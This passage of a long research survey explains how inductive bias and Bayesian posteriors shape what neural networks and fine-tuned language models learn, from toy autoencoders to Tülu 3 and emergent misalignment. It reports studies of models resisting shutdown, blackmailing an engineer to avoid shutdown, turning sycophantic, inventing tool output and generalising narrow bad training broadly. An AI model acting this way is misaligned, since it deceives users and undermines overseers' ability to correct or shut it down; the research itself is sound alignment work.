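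The researchers could weaken the bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve. This works for networks that use tanh, a smooth activation function, but hardly at all for those that use the more common kind, which sets negative values to zero. With a standard deviation of 1, random networks produced functions at every level of complexity about equally often. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks nearly always produced one.

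They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until each network made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker bias. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

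With the stronger bias, the function that training found most often fitted the sample but was typically simpler than the target. The small network often oversimplified even though its objective was correct. The labels contained no mistakes, and the target was the only function with zero loss over all 128 inputs.

When a random half of the inputs is used for training, a function that differs from the target on one input still fits the training data half the time. If it fits and is three bits simpler than the target, then with a = 1 it has eight times the target's posterior probability. A function that differs on five inputs fits only 2.9% of the time, but there are about 265 million such functions, and a few of them may be much simpler than the target.

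To test the Bayesian account, Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the trained networks would be. After m examples, the predicted probability of ending at complexity K is proportional to

P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ

P(K) is the share of random networks with complexity K, and ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. The estimate of ε(K) is an average over the five functions with the fewest errors, and using one function or fifty made little difference. The prediction matched the main pattern in 1,000 training runs, for three targets, several sample sizes and both widths of initial weights. As the sample size m increased, the trained functions clustered near the target's complexity, as expected if more data removes the oversimplification.

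The experiment could weaken the bias towards simplicity but not strengthen it much, so it didn't test the effects of too strong a bias. Theory partly covers this case. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) finds that the priors of ordinary networks follow Zipf's law, under which the second most probable function is half as probable as the first, the third is a third as probable as the first, and so on. A learner whose prior falls off more steeply than this underfits many targets.

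More widely spread initial weights also led to more complex random networks and more test errors on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The researchers could not calculate the likelihoods for networks this large, so they argue from the resemblance to the small task. They also expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases that the optimiser adds, beyond the simplicity of random networks.

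A network can do worse on complex cases even when they are not rare. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on an easy distinction (flowers from aquatic mammals) and a hard one (medium-sized mammals from carnivores), with equal numbers of pictures. The network learned to classify every training picture correctly, but on new pictures from the hard group it did worse than a network trained on that group alone. Bell and Sagun also found that which distinctions are hard depends on the model. The distance between the average pictures of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. A designer therefore can't tell from the data alone which behaviour will be simple for a network.

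### Comparing training runs with posterior samples

Mingard and three co-authors found that SGD and the posterior favour the same functions, but this finding depends on how they counted functions. They trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images, stopping each run once the network had no training errors. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. About 10³⁰ sets of answers are possible, yet the same few kept coming up over a million training runs.

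They drew a million posterior samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network with random weights. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

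For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. That is impressive on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but too imprecise to predict which of two solutions training will produce more often when their probabilities are close. For example, if the posterior favours the intended solution by three to one, a tenfold error could mean that training produces the simplified solution more often.

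Using 100 test images also hides the kind of difference that matters for alignment. A rule that goes wrong in one case in 10,000 gives the same answers as the intended rule on 99% of such test sets, so the method would usually count the two as the same function.

The group also tried a second model, the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. It missed about a third of the functions that SGD found, weighted by how often they came up. According to Mingard's thesis, two low-error functions each appeared in about 5% of SGD runs but had a probability of less than one in 100,000 under this model. The group suspected that the infinitely small steps caused the mismatch. If so, the learning rate helps determine which solution a network reaches.

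### Where training and the posterior part ways

The thesis also reports previously unpublished experiments. In its summary of the results for small, simple tasks, the logarithm of a function's probability under training is approximately proportional to the logarithm of its posterior probability, with a factor of one or slightly more. A factor above one widens the gaps between the functions' probabilities. With a factor of 1.5, a function with 100 times the posterior probability of its rival would come up 1,000 times as often. This would make a simplified solution even more likely before the critical sample size and even less likely after it.

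Training settings that are not part of the posterior, such as batch size, also affect which function a network learns. Networks trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, had a test error of 2.20% with small batches and 2.67% with larger ones, and they reached the most common function more often with small batches. In the earlier paper, changing the learning rate could compensate for changing the batch size.

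The match is worse for a type of network designed for images, trained on CIFAR-10. Its overall error differed from the posterior's by less than two percentage points, but the errors were on different pictures. Samples from the posterior misclassified two of the pictures about 75% of the time, while trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. Average error is therefore a poor test of whether a posterior describes training.

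Mingard thinks the difference arises because training changes the network's features, the values that its earlier layers calculate and pass to the last one. The Gaussian process describes wide networks whose features barely change. In a five-layer network for MNIST, he froze the earlier layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer, which then needed about 1,000 features to fit the training data. When he trained all the layers, 20 features were enough.

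A different mismatch appeared in networks with large initial weights. On MNIST, single samples from the posterior misclassified 41% of test images on average, while networks trained with Adam misclassified 9.8%. Averaging the posterior's predictions would give an error of about 10%, so a trained network resembled the posterior average much more than it resembled a single sample. If the same held for the mouse that has seen one distinguishing maze, it would always go to the corner, instead of in 69% of training runs.

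### Jumps in a toy autoencoder

Researchers need a model whose solutions they can list to check whether a network's posterior switches from a simpler solution to a better one. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input (here, from six numbers to two) and then tries to reconstruct it. The task is feasible because only one of the six numbers is non-zero in any example.

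The network assigns each of the six inputs an arrow in the plane, and in many of its solutions the arrowheads form the corners of a regular polygon. In the hexagon, every input has its own corner. In the pentagon, the network ignores one input. This leaves three weights free, two for the unused arrow and one for an offset called a bias, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) is 3/2 lower than the hexagon's. In a variant of the pentagon, the bias of the ignored input has a particular positive value.

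| Solution | Loss (average squared error) | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different dataset sizes, using ten datasets for each size. The posterior shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, and they had calculated from the free energy formula that this would happen at about 600. So a neural network's posterior can concentrate on a simpler solution with higher loss, then shift away from it at roughly the dataset size that theory predicts.

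The two main terms of the formula alone don't give this number. In this model, the gap in log-probability is half the gap in squared error, or about 0.0103 nats per example. With an LLC gap of 1.5, those two terms give a critical sample size of about 1,000. So the smaller terms matter here, as Murfet told Filan. Below 400 examples, the researchers had trouble telling which polygon a sample belonged to, and they advise against reading much into those results.

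Next they trained the same network by SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and each plateau matched one of the known solutions. The estimated LLC rose whenever the loss dropped. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that every jump between two solutions in training corresponds to a jump of the posterior between the same two as the sample grows. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the jumps they saw, and is inconclusive for those two.

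Not every switch in the posterior appears during training. The clearest one, from the pentagon to the hexagon, never appeared in these runs. Runs that reached the pentagon went on to its variant, which has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss. With 1,000 examples the posterior had already moved to the hexagon, so these networks were at a worse solution that a Bayesian learner with the same data would have left. Chen and colleagues say that the switch may have a low probability at each training step, or that the two regions may be too far apart for training to move between them.

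The test has other limits. The researchers started many of the runs near solutions with four corners, so that several jumps would occur, and the rest from samples of a posterior based on only 100 examples. Their estimates of the LLC ranked solutions correctly but were negative for the most degenerate ones, although the true value cannot be negative. The input that the pentagon solution leaves out is the active one in a sixth of all examples, so the test gives little evidence about solutions that differ only in rare cases.

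### A simpler solution that generalises better

The simpler solution is the worse one in the autoencoder, but most people would prefer it in another well-studied task, called in-context linear regression. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, is given a list of pairs (x, y) in which y is a linear function of x plus noise, and has to predict the next y. The function changes from list to list, so the network must infer it from the earlier pairs. During training, each list's function comes from a fixed set of M functions.

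The network has two good strategies. It can memorise the M functions and work out which one best fits the list, or it can use ridge regression, a standard formula that fits a line to the pairs and shrinks the slope a little towards zero. Ridge regression works for functions the network was not trained on.

As an invented example, suppose that the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the list so far consists of one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.6. Under the memorising strategy, the slope is almost certainly 1, and the estimate is 0.98. Ridge regression gives 0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48. Memorising is far better than ridge regression if the slope comes from the training set, but far worse if the slope is a new one, such as 0.5.

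Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained such networks with different values of M. With few functions, the networks went straight to memorising, and with very many they stayed close to ridge regression. For values in between, they first behaved like ridge regression and later switched to memorising. The researchers explain this by the same tradeoff between loss and complexity. Memorising gives lower loss on the training functions, but it requires storing all of them, which makes the network more complex when M is large. Estimates of the LLC during training fitted this explanation.

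In this task, a preference for simplicity keeps the network at the solution that handles new functions until further training moves it away, so the preference is not a fault in itself. Whether that move counts as a failure of training depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted a network that handles new functions, their objective was incorrect in the sense defined earlier, because memorising is the best solution on the distribution they trained on. The preference for simplicity then partly offsets the incorrect objective while it lasts.

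Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same kind of switch without looking at the network's parameters. They model the network's behaviour as an average of the two strategies, each weighted by a posterior probability that changes during training. This probability is higher for strategies that predict the data well and lower for complex ones. With a few fitted constants, the model closely matched the predictions of transformers throughout training on several tasks. It also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of training functions, and their experiments confirmed this.

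Their model differs from the free energy formula in two ways. Its complexity penalty is fixed from the start, like the description lengths in a simplicity prior, whereas the LLC penalty grows with the logarithm of the sample size. The evidence in their model also grows more slowly than the number of examples, because they assume a network learns less from each example than an ideal Bayesian would. Both models predict a switch from the simpler strategy to the more complex one, so seeing the switch doesn't show which model is right. They would predict different timings for the switch as the number of functions and the length of training vary.

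### Choosing the solution through the training data

If training favors the same solutions as the posterior, a designer might use this to influence which solution a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to do so by choosing the training data. In their test case, small transformers classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned, since a counting network accepts them and a nesting network rejects them.

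Among tied solutions, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. For 30 trained models ranging from pure counting to pure nesting, they estimated how giving each training example slightly more weight would change the LLC. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end stood out as making the nesting solution more complex. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but more closing than opening brackets for most of their length, seemed to do the same for the counting solution.

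They added more strings of one type or the other and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. Both rules reject all the added strings, so none of them is a distinguishing example.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 50% |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The other dataset moved networks towards nesting, but much less reliably. Wang and Murfet had meant it to make counting more complex, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not work for changes as large as these.

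A designer may not know which examples would distinguish between rules that fit the data equally well. This experiment suggests that examples that don't distinguish between the rules can still affect which one a network learns. But to find those examples, the researchers needed networks that had already learned each rule. The more reliable of the two changes also led to the rule that a designer who cares about nesting would not want.

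The results don't prove that the LLC is the cause. Practice on strings with nearly equal counts might make counting easier for SGD to learn for reasons unrelated to the posterior. The Bayesian account also doesn't easily explain why networks trained on the original data learned both rules. Even an LLC gap of 1 would, apart from constants, give the simpler rule odds of 100,000 to 1 after 100,000 examples. Either the two solutions are almost equally complex, or the random start and the order of the data have effects that the posterior leaves out.

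In a second experiment, the researchers influenced the induction circuit of a language model with three million parameters. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token after it will follow again. When the researchers gave no weight in training to the tokens that most engage the circuit, it almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those tokens four times the usual weight, it formed earlier, and the models often had three of the attention heads that do the copying instead of one or two. They trained only four models for each weighting. The experiment shows control over one mechanism, but it is less surprising than the bracket result that a network trained on fewer repeated phrases predicts fewer of them.

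### Training steps are not sample size

A posterior changes as the number of examples grows, while a network changes as the number of training steps grows. In the autoencoder experiment, the network passed through one plateau after another while the sample stayed at 1,000 examples. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis compares jumps in the network during training with jumps in the posterior as examples are added, but no theorem converts steps into examples. Wang and Murfet write that the link between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". An engineer therefore can't use the critical sample sizes calculated from the free energy to determine how long to train.

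The two scales are closer when every batch contains new examples, because each step then adds to the number of examples seen. Even so, a Bayesian learner compares all regions of weight space at every sample size, while SGD can only move from its current weights and may never reach the region that has become the best.

If a ridge of higher loss separates the two solutions, the delay can be enormous. Suppose a Langevin sampler is at the simplified solution, and the loss on the ridge is 0.01 nats per example higher than it is there. With 1,000 examples, the total difference is 10 nats, and the sampler takes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as long to cross as it would without a ridge. With 10,000 examples, the factor is about 10⁴³. More data makes the posterior favour the intended solution but also makes it harder for this sampler to reach that solution.

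Larger samples would not slow SGD in the same way, because SGD's noise comes from the batches. In the idealised case where that noise is equal in all directions, the time to cross the ridge depends on the ridge's height per example, the batch size and the learning rate, but not on the sample size. Lowering the learning rate makes crossings rarer, and engineers usually lower it towards the end of training. Networks with very many weights may also have a path around the ridge, which would make the delay much shorter.

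## Language models trained on correct but limited examples

Developers build a language-model assistant in two main stages. During pretraining, a network learns to predict a very large body of text. During fine-tuning, it learns how to behave as an assistant from a far smaller set of examples. Pretraining acts as the prior for fine-tuning because it leaves the network with weights that already encode many human concepts. A small network that starts from random weights instead gets its prior from its architecture and from how the researchers set those weights.

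This changes which solutions count as simple. A pretrained model that can already recognise cheese only has to learn that cheese matters here. Under Hutter's measure of complexity relative to existing knowledge, a solution is simple if a small change to the starting model produces it, however long its full description is.

In an idealised version, the prior is a bell curve centred on the pretrained weights, with standard deviation σ for each weight. At distance D from the centre, the log prior density is D²/2σ² nats below its peak. With σ = 0.1, it is 50 nats below the peak for a solution at distance 1 and 100 nats below for one at distance 1.41. Suppose the intended solution is the farther one and gains 0.0176 nats per example over the nearer one, as the cheese rule did in the noisy mazes. It then needs about 2,800 examples to reach the same posterior density. This calculation compares single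 points and ignores the volume of good weights around them. A KL penalty also keeps a policy close to its starting model, but it constrains the policy's behaviour instead of its weights.

Nobody can calculate this prior or the exact posterior over a real model's billions of weights, and few developers publish the text they pretrain on. Researchers instead fine-tune a model on examples that fit several rules and see which rule it follows on other inputs. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda posted on a forum, is about which of several policies with similar loss a model tends to learn by default. It suggests that a model learns a policy more easily if it can reuse internal machinery it already has. One reader doubted that "inductive bias" could describe anything as high-level as a tendency to scheme. The agenda's writer agreed that this phrase usually refers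 to something lower-level and tries to avoid the term.

### True facts that a model learned to deny

Tülu 3 is an assistant based on the Llama 3.1 language model. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI have released all its fine-tuning data, including about 940,000 examples of prompts and responses. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced some of the model's odd habits to particular groups of these examples.

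One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches Tülu 3 to disagree with users when they are wrong. About 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent. For example, one asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response correctly says that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also denied true claims in this format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

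All these training responses are correct, but they fit the rule "deny any claim in a question like this" just as well as the intended rule, "deny the claim if it is false". The unintended rule was easier to learn, perhaps because it depends only on the form of the question, whereas the intended rule requires the model to check what it knows about each invention.

To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models on different numbers of false claims that were correctly denied and true claims that were correctly answered. The models denied true claims less often when the data contained fewer denials or more true claims. The true claims are distinguishing examples, because the two rules give different responses to them. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

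Few experiments on language models vary the number of distinguishing examples in this way, though estimating a critical sample size requires it. Even here, the number of invention questions does not by itself determine the result. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000-prompt dataset also made the models less likely to deny true claims, so what they learned from other kinds of disagreement affected how they answered these questions.

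The same data contain 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, and the model sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models. These few correct examples also fit both a narrow rule and a broader one.

Other habits have a different cause. Tülu 3 learned to write "I hope it is correct" in solutions to two-part maths problems from more than 100,000 examples that included the phrase. When researchers varied how many examples contained it, the model's use of it varied too, and models that never saw it in fine-tuning never used it. The model had learned a real regularity in its data, so the objective was at fault, if only trivially. More data of the same kind would have strengthened the habit.

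One of the maths datasets has a more serious flaw. About 65% of its responses use a Python tool for algebra that Tülu 3 cannot run, so the model sometimes invents the tool's output. The dataset's questions often contain LaTeX, a typesetting code. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

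Larger models also learned these associations. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The researchers measured three habits across these versions and found significant effects in all three models, most consistently in the smallest. Later training on preferences and on problems with checkable answers strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

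Tülu 3 also denied true claims less often when unrelated conversations came before the question. Even after ten examples of the unwanted denials, it denied true claims less often than with no context. It seems to have learned to deny inventions mainly when a short question opens a conversation.

The cause of an error is harder to find when a model's training data is secret. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never did so when "2+5" was in brackets. It could clearly do the addition, since its answers to similar questions went on to give the correct total. Outsiders can't tell whether the error came from correct but narrow examples, wrong labels or something else.

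### Reward models and long answers

Reward models also learn from limited examples, usually comparisons between two answers. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on 69 pairs of training and test conditions. The models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed instructions. They favoured personas that resemble internet text, as might be expected if pretraining acts as the prior. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to distinguish following instructions from behaviour that merely accompanies it. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

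A reward model may learn to prefer long answers or lists because it has seen too few distinguishing examples, or because its labels really favour length. In an invented set of comparisons, the better answer is also the longer one in 95% of pairs. In the other 5%, labellers choose the better, shorter answer 70% of the time. The rules "prefer the better answer" and "prefer the longer answer" differ only in those pairs, where each label gives an average of 0.49 bits of evidence for the quality rule. If the length rule starts with a 20-bit advantage, the quality rule needs about 820 comparisons in total to overtake it.

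If people instead choose the longer, worse answer in 60% of those pairs, the length rule has the lower population loss. The objective is then incorrect, and more labels will only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong rule. At exactly 50%, the two rules have the same loss.

| How often the label picks the better answer when it is the shorter one | Comparisons needed to overcome a 20-bit advantage |
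|---|---|
| 90% | 160 |
| 70% | 820 |
| 60% | 3,400 |
| 50% or less | no number is enough |

Label errors and small samples can contribute to the same failure, because a moderate bias towards length makes the sample needed much larger. To separate the two causes, a developer could collect pairs in which the shorter answer is better and ask careful judges to check the labels. If the labels are right and the reward model still scores the longer answers higher, the likely cause is its inductive bias combined with too few such pairs. The same test works for a bias towards lists, using pairs in which the better answer is plain prose.

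### Small datasets with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects that its training data never mention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions. The answers were right-leaning in one version of the dataset, left-leaning in another and balanced in a third. They were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, and they passed moderation.

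The right-leaning data moved the model to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning data moved it to the left. Answers also shifted on everyday subjects, such as food choices and planning a vacation. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. A multiple-choice version that needed no AI judge showed the same pattern. The balanced data also moved the model slightly to the right of the original, so they were not a neutral control.

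Some of the changes were extreme. Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The original model never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics did so in 28% of samples, and the model trained on music questions answered in the voice of a conservative country-music fan did so in 51%.

Suppose a company wants a language model to give market-friendly answers about economics and to stay the same on other subjects. It trains the model only on economics questions, with labels that are all correct for that purpose. The rules "answer economics questions this way" and "answer every question as the kind of person who would write these answers" fit the labels equally well. Another million economics questions would not distinguish them, because the two rules give different answers only on other subjects.

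Another experiment showed that a model can learn a bad lesson from the style of factually correct answers. Graham and colleagues answered 100 food-safety questions accurately in a plain style, then rewrote the same facts in the voice of a wellness magazine. GPT-4.1 started at 0.10 on a scale of credulity about health claims. Training on the plain answers lowered its score by 0.06, while training on the rewritten ones raised it by 0.49. The model trained on the wellness-style answers also challenged users' dangerous delusions less, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

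Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data reduced both shifts. The leftward shift fell by about half but remained significant in all ten topic categories, while the rightward shift remained significant in only two. The economics data also had less effect on Gemma-3, a smaller open model, than on GPT-4.1, with average shifts of 0.04 versus 0.19 to the right and 0.09 versus 0.17 to the left.

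A test that requires no fine-tuning gives some warning of these effects. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt. On economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, it usually shifted the answers in the same direction but much less, and it sometimes missed a change that fine-tuning caused. A developer could therefore use the test to find problems, but not to rule them out.

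In an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and others, a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names behaved as if it lived in the 19th century. A writer from that century would have used those names, so this is a natural conclusion for a learner that already knows how language has changed. For such a learner, a change of date may be a simpler explanation than a list of exceptions for birds.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects of this sort. Each has about 150 prompts and responses, and many look like ordinary training data. Training a small language model on one of these datasets increases one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if from the 19th century. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets increased the same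 behaviour in all five. Models with different architectures and sizes seem to share many of the associations behind these effects, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

People find the effects of a dataset hard to predict. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% for random guesses. A version of GPT-5.6 did so in 86%. Much of its advantage came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. In 21% of trials, the researchers named the specific behaviour that the dataset was meant to produce, compared with 57% for the AI and 12.5% for random guesses.

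Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with side effects, so these figures don't show how often ordinary data have them. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. But the collection shows that a developer can read every example in a dataset, find nothing wrong and still not know what a model will learn from it.

### Measuring how far a narrow lesson spreads

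In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts giving bad answers to unrelated questions. The training answers are deliberately wrong, so this is not an example of a correct objective failing. It still helps measure inductive bias, because "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" fit the medical data equally well.

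*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and a co-author compared the two solutions and found that models reach the general one much more easily than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. Both measures have rough Bayesian counterparts. If an efficient solution is one that needs only a small change to the weights, a prior centred on the starting model would give it more probability. If a stable solution is one whose loss stays low when the weights shift a little, it lies in a broad region, which also raises its posterior probability. Still, neither measure is itself a posterior probability, so the two measures don't give the odds between the solutions.

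Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on risky financial advice, and looked for a better solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same fault. One model and one dataset are too few to show that training can't reach a narrow solution.

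Some of the damage may come from forgetting, since fine-tuning on anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training, even if the new examples teach nothing bad. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The extra misalignment from the downvoted answers is therefore a better measure of what the bad answers taught than their total effect.

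The effect also weakens with distance from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts from real users and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the network layer that gave the best result, so they overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

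The format of the training examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote the examples without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil character. When they used a prompt to give a model such a character, its harmful answers did not depend on distance in this way.

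Graham and colleagues, by contrast, think their economics and music models partly inferred an identity from the data and applied it elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible if a model applies the identity more strongly in contexts that resemble its training data. It would then have learned a solution between the narrow rule and the fully general one.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread more precisely. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then counted such answers in that subject and in others. If p is the rate in the training subject and q is the rate in another, they found roughly

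Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of subjects but are often similar across models. For unsafe medical advice and unsafe do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variation on this scale. It predicted less well for models left out of the fit, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy.

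The runs varied in the amount of training data, the learning rate and the length of training, but their results stayed close to the same line. A developer who adds more medical examples and gets a stronger medical effect can therefore expect more unsafe answers on other subjects. Neither weight decay, a penalty on large weights, nor limiting the model to a simpler kind of update changed the slope much. These methods reduced the spread to other subjects mainly by weakening what the model learned in the training subject.

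Restricting which layers could change worked better. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, and with only the last three it was 0.37. Suppose that in both cases 20% of do-it-yourself answers are unsafe when half the medical ones are. By the time 90% of the medical answers are unsafe, the rate for do-it-yourself advice would be about 49% with early layers and 36% with late ones. (The 20% is invented.)

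The choice of layers can thus act as an inductive bias towards a narrower solution, even with the same examples. But sycophancy spread to other subjects nearly in full whichever layers changed. These experiments did not test whether the choice of layers would also narrow lessons that developers want a model to apply broadly, such as honesty.

### Training on principles and reasons

A developer can try to change the prior instead of the examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model learns from synthetic documents about its "model spec", a written statement of how it should behave.

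In one toy example, two models were first trained on documents from different specs. One spec attributed a taste for certain cheeses to valuing affordable goods, and the other attributed the same taste to pro-American values. Both models then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, but on other questions each generalised according to the value in its own documents. The cheese preferences fit both values equally well, so the earlier training determined which one each model learned.

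Developers can also put the reasons into the fine-tuning examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that AI models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to an unofficial summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses that included ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15%.

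An unexplained refusal to blackmail someone fits many rules, including "refuse when the scenario looks like a test". If the response also gives a reason, the model has to predict that reason too, and a rule about tests predicts it badly. Explanations can therefore distinguish between rules that recommend the same action. Part of the gain from training on responses with deliberation may come simply from the extra text they contain.

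The summary also reports that 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. If that is right, the number of examples a model needs depends heavily on what they contain, and a critical sample size for one kind of training data may be badly wrong for another.

There is evidence that such effects can fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on aligned or misaligned documents from an earlier study by other researchers. The misaligned documents made models behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the models learned to reason. Models trained on either kind of document scored similarly in more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

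OpenAI describes these results as early, and its documents were different from the specs in the cheese experiment. Both findings could be right, because a prior matters most when the later data fit more than one explanation equally well, as the cheese preferences did, and long further training may contain enough evidence to outweigh it. But no one has measured how much training that takes, so the cheese result does not guarantee that a spec will still guide a finished model.

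### When the prior corrects the feedback

A strong prior can also help when the labels are wrong. In experiments by Collin Burns and others in 2023, strong models trained on weaker models' labels corrected some of the errors in those labels. They did so more reliably if they had first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) takes this as evidence that a model can correct feedback when the intended concept is simpler for it than the mistakes in the feedback. The model would have to memorise random mistakes one by one, but it could reproduce a systematic mistake, such as approving of whatever the user says, by learning a single short rule.

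To address systematic mistakes, Harris and colleagues attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When the model is used, they give it a description of a better evaluator than any in its training data. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases when the training articles had correct descriptions of their slant, compared with 49.8% when they had no descriptions and 49.4% when the descriptions were randomly shuffled. The extra text alone therefore did not help.

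The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method recovered a little less than half of the drop caused by the slanted data. The exact percentages are uncertain because the AI judge that scored the answers came from the same family as the model that wrote the articles.

In another test, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 from problem to problem. If s is evenly spread over that range, it averages 1. A model that can't see s then earns the same on average by always agreeing as by always telling the truth, and more training problems would not change that.

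Without a label for s, the trained models made about as many sycophantic errors as the original, with a false-positive rate of 47.9% compared with 47.4%. Their accuracy was 51.5%. The original model's habit of agreeing had in effect settled the tie. When the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, the average false-positive rate fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%. These figures were measured with a description of a strict evaluator that the models had never trained with. Results varied widely across the nine runs. The models learned to adjust to the evaluator in six runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

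## Whether the intended values are the complex solution

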